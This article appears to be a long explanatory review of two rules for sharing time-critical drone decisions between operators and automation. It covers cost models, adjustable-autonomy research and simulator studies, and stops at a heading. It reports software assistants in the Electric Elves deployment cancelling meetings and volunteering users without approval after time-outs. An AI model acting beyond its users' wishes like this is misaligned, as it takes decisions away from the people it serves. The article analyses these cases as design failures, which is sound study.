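# Management by consent and management by exception for time-critical drone decisions

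## What the two rules are and how they differ

Management by consent and management by exception are two rules for sharing a decision between a person and an automated system. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. Both are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes while automation does the continuous work. The choice between them matters for drones because one operator may supervise several at once and some proposed actions lose their value within seconds.

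### One request, four designs

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a drone is flying along a planned route at 50 metres per second. An air-defence radar switches on ahead, and the edge of the area it threatens is 1,500 metres away, or 30 seconds. The drone's planning software finds a way round. The drone needs about 500 metres to turn, so it can take the new route only within the next 20 seconds. A request, meaning any message that asks the operator to approve, reject or veto a proposed action, appears on the operator's screen.

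Design A asks for approval and waits as long as it takes for an answer. Design B asks for approval but withdraws the proposal if no answer comes within 20 seconds. Design C also asks and waits 20 seconds, but takes the new route if no answer comes. Design D announces the turn, counts down 20 seconds and turns without asking for approval.

| Design | Operator approves at 8 s | Operator rejects at 8 s | Operator says nothing |
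|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wait indefinitely | Turns at 8 s | Keeps the old route | Keeps the old route; the proposal stays open |
| B. Wait, then drop the proposal | Turns at 8 s | Keeps the old route | Keeps the old route; the proposal disappears at 20 s |
| C. Wait, then act | Turns at 8 s | Keeps the old route | Turns at 20 s |
| D. Act after a fixed veto window | Turns at 20 s, or at once if the screen has a "go now" button | Keeps the old route | Turns at 20 s |

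All four designs produce much the same flight when the operator answers. They differ only in the last column, which makes A and B management by consent and C and D management by exception. Design C is the misleading one because its screen asks for approval, so an operator may mistake it for management by consent and wrongly believe that nothing happens without a click.

A and B still differ in how they treat late answers. Under A, an operator who returns to the screen at 40 seconds and clicks "approve" sends the drone onto a route computed for a position it left long ago. B prevents this, but it also discards a sound answer given at 21 seconds.

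Silence is also hard to interpret. The operator may agree, have missed the request, be busy with another aircraft or still be reading. The radio link may also have failed. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, a master's thesis on drone operation, gives the aviation definition of a "lost link": the control station has lost contact in one or both directions, and the pilot can no longer affect the flight, monitor it, or do either. If the link is down, design D turns even though nobody saw the countdown, and design A flies on into the threat. Keeping the old route has consequences just as turning does, and which default is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

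### What the designer sets

The default action is what the drone does if the operator doesn't respond before the deadline. It can be something other than the two routes on the screen, such as circling short of the threat until somebody answers. The drone would then need consent to take the new route but could start circling without it, so a single request can contain both rules.

The veto window is the time between the announcement of an action and its automatic execution. In the example, geometry limits it to at most 20 seconds. The window must also give people enough time to notice a message and judge it, which may be longer than the geometry allows. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built a simulator in which one person supervised four drones on a strike against air defences. In its most automated version, the computer armed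 and fired the weapons itself when the drone was at the designated target and inside its time slot. The drone also had to be armed before it could fire. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a box appeared beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action. The simulation ran at about four times real speed, so the 30 seconds do not carry over directly to a real strike.

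The designer also chooses what information comes with the request. "Turning in 20 seconds" gives the operator less information than a map showing the threat, both routes and the new arrival time. In the simulator, the colour of the box indicated which step was coming. But notices that commanders had cancelled a target appeared in a separate chat window, so the prompt to decide and the reason for a veto could be in different places on the screens.

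It also matters whether the action can be undone. A veto that comes five seconds late is still useful if the drone has only turned, because it can turn back with some loss of fuel and time, but nobody can recall a bomb once it has been released. Splitting an irreversible action into steps restores some room for a late response. In Cummings and Mitchell's design, an operator who missed the arming box had another chance at the firing box.

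### Where the scale and the names come from

Both rules were published well before anyone flew several drones from one desk. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a short selection, and at level 4 a single suggestion.

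Level 5 is management by consent. In the wording that Reynolds reproduces, the "computer selects action and implements it if human approves". Level 6 is management by exception, in which the "computer selects action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person. At level 7 it always reports, at 8 it reports on request, at 9 it reports if its program requires it, and at 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

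In Cummings and Mitchell's version of level 6, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", rather than "plenty of time". Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to judge a route change and the system allows two. That system meets the "restricted time" wording but not the "plenty of time" wording, under which it is in practice a level 7 system, because the operator can't judge the change in time to veto it. The scale also doesn't account for the length of the window, the information on the screen or whether the action can be undone, so two systems at the same level can make very different demands on their operators.

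As terms for automation, the two names trace to Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center, who wrote about airliners. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) arranges the pilot's possible roles on a scale from direct manual control to autonomous operation, which needs no attention from the pilot. Management by consent and management by exception lie towards the autonomous end. Under management by consent, the automation pursues its goals on its own but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts the next phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Billings's example, the earliest he knew of in aircraft automation, was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action.

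Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the flight requires and does it "unless the pilot takes exception". The example is the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route from one end to the other unless the pilots enter a change, as they often must when air traffic control alters their clearance during the descent. The pilot can object at any time, but the system doesn't announce each turn or set a deadline for stopping it. Billings's definition doesn't include the veto window that is so important in drone designs.

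Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do, whereas even capable and motivated pilots tire and lose focus when the aircraft needs little from them. The consent had to be informed, however, and Billings thought that researchers still had to find out how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. Pilots seem to have shared the preference. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, respondents strongly favoured consent and most often gave control as the reason. They moved towards exception when the task was less critical, and also when time was short and when workload was high, as is ordinarily the case for someone supervising several drones under threat.

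### Three nested control tasks

A drone does several kinds of work at the same time, and a designer need not put them all under the same rule. Cummings and Mitchell describe three nested control loops. The innermost is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable and moving as aerodynamics requires. The next is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and payload management, in which a person or a system watches the sensors and decides how to respond to what they pick up. A fourth loop, which checks the health of the aircraft's systems, runs alongside the others and gets attention only occasionally. Each of the three nested loops depends on those inside it, so if the flying fails, navigation and the mission fail too.

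The loops also run at different speeds. No operator can approve each movement of a control surface, so requiring consent makes no sense in the innermost loop when one person supervises several drones. An operator may have tens of seconds to decide on a route change, and anywhere from almost no time to many minutes to decide on a target. Cummings and Mitchell therefore objected to earlier experiments that gave a whole system a single level of automation. Readers of those experiments cannot tell which loop's automation helped or hurt the operator. In their own simulator, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied it only in the outer loop.

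*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a later review by some of the same researchers, applied this idea to nine experimental conditions from other people's published studies, giving each loop its own level. Flying was fully automatic in all nine, but the other loops varied. In one condition from a study by Dixon and colleagues, navigation was at the level of consent and the operator ran the mission by hand. In a study of search munitions by Lewis and colleagues, navigation was fully automatic and the mission loop was between consent and exception. The reviewers call these levels approximate, and they assigned them after the fact to studies that were about other questions.

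*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) splits each task further, into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and lets each stage have its own mode. It also raises the question of who picks the mode, since the operator and the machine may prefer different ones. If the mode can change in flight, the operator has to know which rule currently applies, because an operator's silence blocks a turn under management by consent but permits it under management by exception.

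Even when each loop has its own rule, a decision in one can affect another. Suppose the drone with the radar ahead takes a three-minute detour under management by exception, but needs consent to release its weapon. In the strikes that Cummings and Mitchell simulated, a drone might have only a narrow slot over its target, because friendly forces could be in the area at all other times. In that case, a detour that looked harmless in the navigation loop would cancel the strike, or move it to a dangerous time, before the operator had any mission decision to approve.

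### In the loop, on the loop and other loose labels

Writers on drones and weapons often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". "Human in the loop" usually means that the machine waits for a person's approval, which is management by consent. "Human on the loop" usually means that the machine proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. This is close to management by exception but not identical, because an operator "on the loop" may get an announcement and a countdown before every action, or may only have the power to take over. In the landing mode that Saget and colleagues call "auto with veto", the operator has the power to take over by disconnecting the autopilot and landing the aircraft by hand.

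"In the loop" is used even more loosely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues use it strictly when they write that consent could overload operators, who "must always be in the loop". Cummings and Mitchell call their simulator study a "human-in-the-loop experiment", but they mean only that live people took part. In one version, the weapons fired unless somebody objected. Billings writes that a pilot with automatic assistance remains in the control loop, meaning the feedback between hand and aircraft, which involves no approval. Someone can also be formally in the loop, clicking "approve" on every request, without knowing what is going on.

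The names of the two rules also change meaning from one source to another. Billings remarks in passing that, on a strict reading, even a yaw damper (a device that steadies an aircraft against swinging from side to side) works by consent, since the pilot can switch it off. On that reading, almost any machine with an off switch would qualify. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, use "management by exception" for a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and the controller becomes a manager of exceptions. An exception in that system is a situation that needs the controller, not an objection to an announced action.

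Level numbers can also be misleading because scales differ. Reynolds places consent at levels 6 and 7 and exception at levels 8 and 9 of a different ten-level scale, by Kaber and Endsley. A "level 6" system waits for approval on their scale but acts without it on the other.

Readers can safely interpret a study only if they know what its system did when the operator said nothing, and which action that silence applied to. Cummings and Mitchell treat their "active" design, at level 4, as the nearest thing to management by consent and their "super-active" design as management by exception. The active design pointed out coming bottlenecks in the schedule and suggested changes, but the schedule stayed as it was unless the operator made them. The super-active design gave no such advice. It armed and fired the weapons, so a bomb was released if the operator said nothing. A difference between the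 two designs' scores could therefore come from the advice, the automatic firing or the rule.

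## A cost model of waiting and acting

The four designs in the radar example differed mainly when the operator said nothing, so a comparison of the two rules can start with the costs of unanswered requests. The simple model below counts only those costs. It is an illustration with invented costs, not a published result.

### The break-even condition

Suppose operators answer the same requests, equally fast and equally well, under both rules. Let $p$ be the share of unanswered proposals that are wrong. Let $W$ be the cost of a wrongful action (one the drone should not have carried out) and $M$ the cost of a missed action (one it should have carried out but didn't).

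Under management by exception every unanswered proposal goes ahead, so the wrong ones do harm and the average cost is $pW$ per unanswered proposal. Under management by consent none of them goes ahead. The right ones are lost, at an average cost of $(1-p)M$. Exception is cheaper when

$$pW < (1-p)M, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p < \frac{M}{M+W}.$$

If the operator leaves 20 of 100 requests unanswered and $p$ is 5%, one of those 20 proposals is wrong and 19 are right.

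| Proposed action | $W$ | $M$ | Break-even $p$ | Cost under exception | Cost under consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon release | 100 | 1 | 1/101, about 1% | 1 × 100 = 100 | 19 × 1 = 19 |
| Route change | 2 | 1 | 1/3, about 33% | 1 × 2 = 2 | 19 × 1 = 19 |

Consent gives the lower expected loss for the weapon and exception does for the route, because the ratio of $W$ to $M$ differs. The machine's accuracy and the operator's workload are the same in both rows. At $p$ = 5%, the two rules have the same expected loss when a wrongful action is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

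The condition doesn't depend on the number of unanswered requests. If the operator missed 2 requests instead of 20, all four costs would fall to a tenth and the ranking would stay the same. Adding staff at the control station therefore makes the choice of rule less important but doesn't change which rule is better. The use of a weapon doesn't by itself determine the better rule either. For an interceptor fired at a missile that is about to hit a crowded ship, $M$ could exceed $W$, which would put the break-even point above one half.

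### Delay, checking and unusual events

So far, the model gives a correct action the same value whenever it happens. Suppose instead that each second of delay reduces the value of the route change by 0.025. An automatic turn at the end of the 20-second window then saves only 0.5 compared with a missed turn, half as much as an immediate one, and the break-even $p$ drops from 33% to 20%.

Delay also affects the requests that the operator does answer. Suppose that, of the 80 answered proposals, the operator rejects the 4 that are wrong and approves the other 76 after 8 seconds. Design B, which asks and then drops the proposal, has a total cost of 34.2. Design C, which asks and then acts, has a total cost of 26.7. Design D, which counts down the full 20 seconds, has a total cost of 49.5 if it has no "go now" button, because each of the 76 approved turns waits an unnecessary 12 seconds. With these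 numbers, management by exception is better than management by consent only if the operator has that button.

Operators may also check proposals less carefully under one rule than under the other. If the operator catches all 4 wrong proposals under consent but only 2 under exception, exception costs 6 for the route change, still well below the 19 for consent, and 300 for the weapon. Consent could instead make operators less careful, if having to approve everything leads them to click without reading. A single mistaken approval among the 80 answered weapon requests raises the cost of consent from 19 to 119, above the 100 under exception. So for severe actions the result depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it.

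Here $p$ is the error rate among the proposals that nobody answered, which may differ from the machine's overall error rate. Treating the two as equal is the assumption most likely to mislead. In an unusual event, the planner is more likely to be wrong and the operator is more likely to be overloaded. For instance, jamming could cut the radio link and corrupt the position data the planner uses. The following figures keep the earlier totals of 5 wrong proposals and 20 unanswered ones but concentrate both in unusual events.

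| | Routine | Unusual | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unanswered requests | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Unanswered and wrong, on average | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Now $p$ is 2 in 20, or 10%, although the machine is still wrong only 5% of the time. The better rule stays the same for the route change and the weapon, but it changes for a sensor task with $W$ = 10 and $M$ = 1, such as turning a camera away from a convoy to look at something else. At 5%, exception costs 10 and consent costs 19. At 10%, exception costs 20 and consent costs 18, so a designer who used the overall error rate would wrongly choose exception.

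### Ask, buy time, take the decision back

The break-even condition covers what should happen at the deadline, but not when the deadline should be or whether the machine could move it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) treats all three questions as one problem. The work was on software assistants for an office, but the structure also applies to a drone that needs an answer from a busy person.

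Scerri and colleagues describe the machine's behavior as a "transfer-of-control strategy", a sequence planned in advance and built from three kinds of step. In step H, a human has the decision. In step A, the agent (the software) makes it. In step D, the agent changes its arrangements with others to gain time. H alone means asking and waiting indefinitely, which is design A of the radar example. H(20)A means asking, waiting 20 units of time and then letting the software decide, which is design C if the software decides to turn. HDHA means asking, gaining time, continuing to wait for the person and finally taking the decision back. They also count a choice not to act as an autonomous decision, so design B, which drops the proposal at the deadline, ends with the machine deciding too.

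To compare strategies they calculate expected utility, the average value of the outcome weighted by probability. A decision is worth its expected quality minus the cost of having waited for it. Quality covers both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do, so this is where $p$, $W$ and $M$ enter. For the strategy "ask, wait until time $T$, then act", the formula is

$$EU = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H(t)-C(t)]\,dt \;+\; S(T)\,[Q_A(T)-C(T)].$$

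$Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $C(t)$ is the cost of delaying the decision until time $t$. The function $f(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time $t$, and $S(T)$ is the probability that no answer has come by $T$. The integral sums over the times at which the human might answer, and the last term covers the case in which no answer comes by $T$ and the agent takes over.

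### When to stop waiting

The best $T$ is the one at which the slope of this formula is zero. If the two qualities don't change over time, that happens when

$$\frac{f(T)}{S(T)}\,(Q_H-Q_A) = C'(T).$$

The fraction on the left is the chance, per second, that a person who hasn't answered yet will answer now. Multiplying it by the advantage of the human's decision over the machine's gives the benefit of waiting one more second. The right-hand side is the loss from waiting that second. The machine should wait as long as the benefit exceeds the loss.

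In the route change example, if the operator never errs and the machine turns by default, the advantage of the human's decision is $pW$ = 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If an operator who hasn't answered yet has a 10% chance per second of doing so, another second of waiting is worth 0.01. If the loss from delay grows at a rate of 0.001 per second after one second, 0.002 after two, and so on, the machine should stop waiting after 10 seconds, when that rate reaches 0.01. If the automatic action were the weapon release, the advantage would be 5 and the machine should wait 500 seconds. The target would probably be long gone by then, so in practice this would be management by consent.

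If the operator's chance of answering is 5% per second instead of 10%, the best window for the route change shrinks from 10 seconds to 5. A slower operator gets less time because each extra second is less likely to bring an answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants level 6 automation to leave "plenty of time" for a veto. The best window can be too short for most people to use, and the request then interrupts them for little benefit.

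Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that has asked a person to decide should never take the decision back if the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. Waiting then has the same prospects at every later moment as it had at the start, so if it was worth starting, it is worth continuing. A drone flying towards a radar doesn't meet the first condition, because the cost of waiting jumps when the drone passes the last point at which it can turn. The second condition is doubtful for any operator, since someone who overlooked a message when it appeared is probably less likely to answer in the fortieth second than in the fifth.

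An agent can delay a decision to give a person more time to answer. The office agent could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, which annoyed the other participants but put off the point at which they would be sitting in a room waiting. A drone could circle short of the threat, which would use fuel and make it late. Such a delay is worthwhile when it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than the cost it adds. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, the benefit was greatest when the person's chance of answering was moderate, because extra time helps little if the person will answer quickly anyway or is out of reach.

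Postponing again is not always worthwhile either. A third postponement uses up more goodwill than the first, and a drone eventually runs low on fuel. No strategy or number of postponements is best in every situation. In simulations, decision-makers were chosen at random, and each group included one that could answer instantly but less well. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable member and wait. If the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that member a brief chance to decide and then act.

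### The Electric Elves deployment

Scerri and colleagues developed this theory after a simpler system failed in their own workplace. Electric Elves was a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant that rescheduled meetings when the user was late, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. The hardest thing the assistant regularly had to decide was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time.

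In the early version, the assistants learned from examples when to decide for themselves and when to ask. An assistant that asked would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted on its own. The system improved, but once it ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose, and another volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation after a time-out. Tambe's assistant also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. In a fourth error, which did not involve an unanswered question, an assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

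The replacement computed its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or cost of each step. An algorithm then finds the action with the best expected total in each state, counting later steps. In the basic version, a state records who controls the decision, whether that person has answered and what time it is. The agent can hand over control, wait or buy time. Waiting for one interval leads either to an answer, with a probability taken from the response-time distribution, or to the same situation one interval later and at a higher cost. Buying time sets the clock back but adds a cost.

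The version for meetings had about 2,800 states per meeting because it divided time finely and also tracked the user's location. It assigned an explicit cost to a wrong cancellation, so the assistant asked before cancelling. One long postponement was better in the model than many short ones, and the designers ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also add absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on the assistant acting on its own in the five minutes before a meeting, and these overrode any gain in expected utility. A drone designer could similarly require consent for weapon release whatever the cost estimates are, and let the calculation govern everything else.

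Scerri and colleagues used the simpler formulas to calculate the following values, which compare four strategies. The user participates actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones.

| Situation | Act without asking | Ask, wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
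| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking the user was worth a lot when the user was at a desk, but it had no advantage over acting at once when the user was away and many people were waiting. The enormous losses from waiting indefinitely, such as seven trillion units for a late meeting, deserve less attention because they were not measured and result from assuming that waiting costs grow exponentially.

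About ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the postponements on their own. None of the four serious errors recurred after the change of method, and the remaining mistakes were mostly requests sent a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

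The result is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. The new version introduced explicit costs, planning ahead and the option to gain time all at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The developers were also among the users. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld computer, which is slow for a drone in danger.

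The auctions that assigned research presentations did not need the full decision process. They took place under much the same conditions each time, and three lines of code for "ask, then act" closed them at nearly the same moments as the full process had. A fixed time limit can be good enough where response times and costs hardly vary. It failed for meetings because a director's meeting and an informal chat had the same five-minute limit.

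Remote robots provide a test closer to drones, but a weak one. Goodrich and colleagues measured how performance under four control schemes changed as an operator gave less attention, and found that it fell less under the more autonomous schemes. Scerri and colleagues later calculated curves of the same general shape from their model, but they already knew the experimental results and matched only the shape.

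### Late answers and disagreements

The Electric Elves model treats a human answer as correct whenever it comes. It also divides time into steps, which causes problems when decisions must be made within seconds. Coarse steps can miss the right moment to act, and fine ones multiply the number of states until the computation becomes too slow. *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time; Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) addressed both problems. It used a simulated disaster in which an incident commander and six software-controlled fire engines had to divide their effort among several fires. In earlier, similar simulations, human advice had sometimes made the team perform worse because the commander had the overall picture but lacked the local details that each engine had.

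In this model, either the human or the agents are responsible for the decision. Once one side has decided, the other agrees or objects. The four possible actions are transferring responsibility for the decision, making it, resolving a disagreement and executing the result. The time each action takes is described by a probability distribution, and the solution gives the best action for every possible amount of time remaining. A result has value only if it arrives before the deadline.

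Schurr and colleagues assumed that the human took about 3 seconds to decide and the agents about half a second. With these durations, if the human held the decision with more than 3.6 seconds left, it was best to let the human decide. With less time, the agents took the decision back and made a quicker one of lower average quality. The human's chance to veto therefore ends before the deadline, when an answer would probably come too late to be used.

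The same logic applies to disagreements. If the human objected to the agents' decision and resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, trying to resolve it was worthwhile only with at least 14.8 seconds left. With less time, the agents executed their own decision. If the agents disputed the human's decision and there was no time to discuss it, they executed the human's decision.

Schurr and colleagues then tested a disputed human decision in the fire simulator, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. Over 50 runs per condition, their method saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The advantage shrank as resolving the dispute took longer, and was smallest when resolution times averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, because under a normal distribution only about 5% of those disputes would be resolved within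 8.7 seconds. With the same average and a standard deviation of 6, about 29% would be. Setting a window therefore requires knowing the spread of response times as well as the average, since both affect the chance of an answer before the deadline.

A program simulated the human in these runs, and its speed and accuracy were assumptions. One assumption is puzzling because resolving a disagreement is supposed to increase the reward, yet the stated reward for a human decision is 6 when the agents agree with it and 7.5 when they don't. The two figures may have been swapped in print.

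### Inputs that somebody has to measure

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) puts both rules into one cost model for delivery robots and self-driving cars. Under "verified autonomy", the system needs approval before each action, as in management by consent. Under "supervised autonomy", it acts while a person stands by to override it, which is close to management by exception without the announced countdown. During operation, the system estimates from experience how often people approve, reject or override an action in each kind of situation. It then chooses the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the human's effort. It must get a person's permission before trying a level that its designers had not allowed.

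However, this model leaves out the event that matters most for time-critical drones, an unanswered request. Under verified autonomy, it assumes that the person always approves or rejects. Under supervised autonomy, it counts the absence of an override in the system's favour. Basich and colleagues treat the highest level that a system can handle without overrides as its true competence. This is reasonable if the supervisor is watching, but if the supervisor has stopped checking, overrides become rarer and the system looks more competent than it is.

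Scerri and colleagues also note that their model treats each decision in isolation. This is a problem for anyone who supervises several aircraft, because sending many requests to the same person makes a prompt answer to each less likely. The response-time distribution therefore depends partly on how often the drones send requests, and if five drones each calculate their best window separately, all five will overestimate the chance of a prompt answer. The model also leaves out actions that the agent takes first and the user can reverse afterwards, as with many route changes.

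Experiments can measure only part of $W$ and $M$, such as fuel and lost time. A commander or a lawmaker has to judge how much worse it is to strike a cancelled target than to miss a valid one. The break-even condition makes this a little easier because it requires only the ratio of $W$ to $M$, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough.

Someone can measure $p$ by reviewing the proposals that nobody answered and establishing which were wrong, but a lower threshold requires more proposals. For the route change, eight unanswered proposals in a row without an error would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one third. For the weapon, the threshold of 1/101 would require about 300 in a row. Those 300 would also have to come from conditions like those in which the weapon will be used, including the unusual events in which silence and error are both more common.

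Even a perfect record of that kind would only show how operators behaved under the rule in force at the time. The only way to test the assumption that they answer and check the same way under the other rule is to have people work under both.

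## Simulator experiments that compare the two rules

Experiments in which people worked under both rules in drone simulators produced conflicting results. Management by consent did best in a 2002 experiment, a 2004 follow-up apparently found no difference, and management by exception scored highest in a 2005 strike simulation. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the experiments differed in the operators' tasks, their workload and what the simulator did when nobody answered.

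### One win for consent and two draws

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones with a decision aid that was correct either 95% or 100% of the time. The review *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that consent brought the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the aid was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it improved when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

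The cost model does not predict this result for a perfect aid. If every proposal is right, every unanswered proposal should go ahead, so exception cannot do worse than consent. Any advantage for consent would then have to come from how people work under it. Operators who must approve each step may follow the mission more closely, and the awareness ratings fit that explanation. With 12 participants, though, chance could also account for much of the result.

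Later accounts conflict on the results of the follow-up, *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2004). Cummings and Mitchell wrote in 2006 that consent had produced the best performance and awareness in the first experiment but that there was "no difference" in the second. A year later, in *Automation Architecture*, they and their co-authors cited both experiments as evidence that consent was superior.

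The 2006 account is more believable because it gives a separate result for each experiment, while the 2007 review summarizes them together. Elsewhere, the review cites only the 2002 experiment when it describes consent as preferable. The follow-up should therefore count as a tie, not as a second result in favor of consent.

In two Air Force evaluations with a multi-drone simulator, participants preferred to respond themselves rather than leave decisions to the automation. This preference could also explain why an experiment finds no difference between the two rules. If everyone answers before the deadline, designs B and C from the radar example produce the same route, so the experiment can't detect an effect of the default action, however many people take part.

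In Reynolds's thesis experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, pilots, air traffic controllers and others flew a simulated drone under the two rules. Performance, workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the rules. This does not show that the rules are equivalent, because showing that would take an experiment large enough to detect any difference that matters in practice.

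### The MIT strike simulation

The simulator with the yellow arming boxes and red firing boxes comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) give the fullest account of the experiment in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. They recruited ten men and two women, most of them trainee or serving officers. Nine had flown aircraft, for about 120 hours on average, but none had experience operating drones beyond limited use of remote-controlled planes.

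Each participant trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. The quiet session contained 7 events that forced a change of plan, such as a new threat area, a new target or a system failure that sent a drone home. The busy session contained 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. Each session had 19 targets. At every target, a 10-second arming window came just before a 20-second firing window, and a drone that missed its windows lost the target unless the operator got the deadline moved.

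Mitchell and colleagues assigned three people at random to each of four designs:

- The manual group read the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive group saw the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active group had the timeline, warnings of coming bottlenecks and suggestions for postponing particular strikes.
- The super-active group had the timeline, and the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it.

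In the first three groups, the operator had to click to arm and click again to fire. Only the super-active group worked under management by exception.

The table below lists the main results. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the design made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | p for differences among the four designs | How exception compared |
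|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 0.076 | Better than active in the busy session (p = 0.032), not significantly better than manual or passive |
| Total waiting time | 0.018 | Less than manual (p = 0.022), with weaker evidence against active (0.053) and passive (0.078) |
| Situation awareness, rated by observers | 0.112 | Better than active in the busy session (p = 0.034) |
| Strikes on cancelled targets | 0.878 | No significant difference |
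| Workload, rated by the operators | 0.779 | No significant difference |

The number of replanning events affected scores much more clearly than the design did. Scores were significantly lower in the busy session (p = 0.001), and the four designs did not differ significantly in the quiet one.

### How the score treated the two kinds of error

An operator who met every objective scored 1,000, the maximum. Mitchell and colleagues gave points for each valid target destroyed and for each required damage assessment, in which the drone stayed to check the result of the strike. They took points away for strikes on cancelled targets, hits from enemy fire and late returns to base.

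These points imply values for $W$ and $M$, the losses from a wrongful and a missed action. Operators lost 45 points for striking a cancelled target and failed to earn the same number when they missed a valid target of average priority. When they missed a high-priority target, they typically gave up 82.5 points, because they also missed the points for the damage assessment. $W$ therefore equals $M$ for average-priority targets, and management by exception has the lower expected loss as long as fewer than half of the unanswered proposals are wrong.

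Missed targets also far outnumbered wrongful strikes on cancelled targets, by 74 to 8 over the whole experiment. Mitchell and colleagues list the share of operators who missed each target, which works out to 60 misses in the busy sessions and 14 in the quiet ones. If each error counts 1, wrongful strikes make up about a tenth of the total. If a wrongful strike counts 100, as in the weapon-release example of the cost model, the strikes add up to 800 and the misses to 74.

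A design that fires on time will score well on a measure like this even if it sometimes fires at the wrong target. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that bombing a wrong target is probably much worse than missing a target or a damage assessment. The exception group's high score is therefore good evidence of punctuality but little help in deciding whether to let a weapon fire by default.

### Why the active group did badly

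The exception group scored significantly higher than the active group but not the other groups, so interpreting the result depends on why the active group had trouble. Operators in every group could ask for a later deadline for a strike. Requests were almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead and certain to fail if made at the last moment. The active design highlighted periods up to 15 minutes ahead when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested which deadline to move.

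The predictions were less reliable further ahead, but the display did not show this. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators under pressure treated all predicted bottlenecks as equally likely. In the busy session, the active group made about 27 delay requests per person, compared with 16 in the passive group, 12 under management by exception and 5 in the manual group. Moving one deadline often created a conflict somewhere else. Some operators kept requesting the same delay until the last possible moment while other drones waited.

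Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the display had led people to try to perfect the whole schedule when they only had time to deal with the next few minutes. They thought this result was more likely than their other results to be specific to their design. Management by exception did better than an advisory display that had backfired, but it might not do better than a system that simply displays "Fire now?" and waits for an answer.

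### Waiting times

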